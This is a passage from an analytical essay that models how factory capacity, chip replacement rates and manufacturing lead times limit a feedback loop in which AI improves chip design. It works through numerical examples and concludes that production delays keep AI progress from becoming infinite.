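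*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on US firms and finds that patents per unit of research input have risen, while firms' growth after accounting for patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and the data cover many industries, so this doesn't change r for chips, which already measures final gains in price-performance. But it suggests that an AI system could produce far more ideas without a proportional increase in growth, if turning ideas into products is the limiting step.

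### The loop runs through factories

A better chip design helps AI research only after factories have made the chips and AI developers have installed them. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, each providing one unit of computing power. Each year 30% of all chips, old and new alike, wear out and factories replace them. If a new design doubles the speed of every chip made from now on, total computing power rises to 130 units after one year, 151 after two and 166 after three. After three years, AI developers have gained only about two-thirds of the extra computing power the design will eventually provide.

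The feedback from better chips works faster when companies are also building and equipping more factories, because the better design spreads faster. If total computing power was going to grow 2.6-fold in a year, as it recently did, from 100 units to 260, then 190 of the units at the end of the year would be new. Doubling the speed of the new chips would raise the total to 450, a gain of 73% within a year instead of 30%.

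Better price-performance currently accounts for about 44% of the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold (on a log scale), and higher spending accounts for the rest. If factories couldn't expand and higher spending only raised chip prices, AI research would lose much of its recent growth in computing power, even if designers kept improving chips at the same rate.

AI companies could avoid some of the wait by moving existing chips from other work to chip research. Raising the share of computing power used for this from 1% to 10% would increase this AI research tenfold without any new chips. Companies can do this only once or twice before they run out of chips to move, and each shift takes computing power away from paying customers.

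The time needed to make chips also prevents the singularity in the equations. Even if thinking took no time, a new design on an existing production line would need about 13 months to reach buyers, so better chips could feed back into research only four times in five years. Engineers could start on the next design earlier, but only with the computing power already installed. Because each year's research would depend on chips designed more than a year before, progress could keep accelerating but never become infinite on a particular date.

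In the more gradual scenarios that Forethought considers plausible, software and chip technology aren't enough to make AI progress accelerate. Delays in building factories and making chips keep progress at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, and it speeds up later as robots take over that work too.
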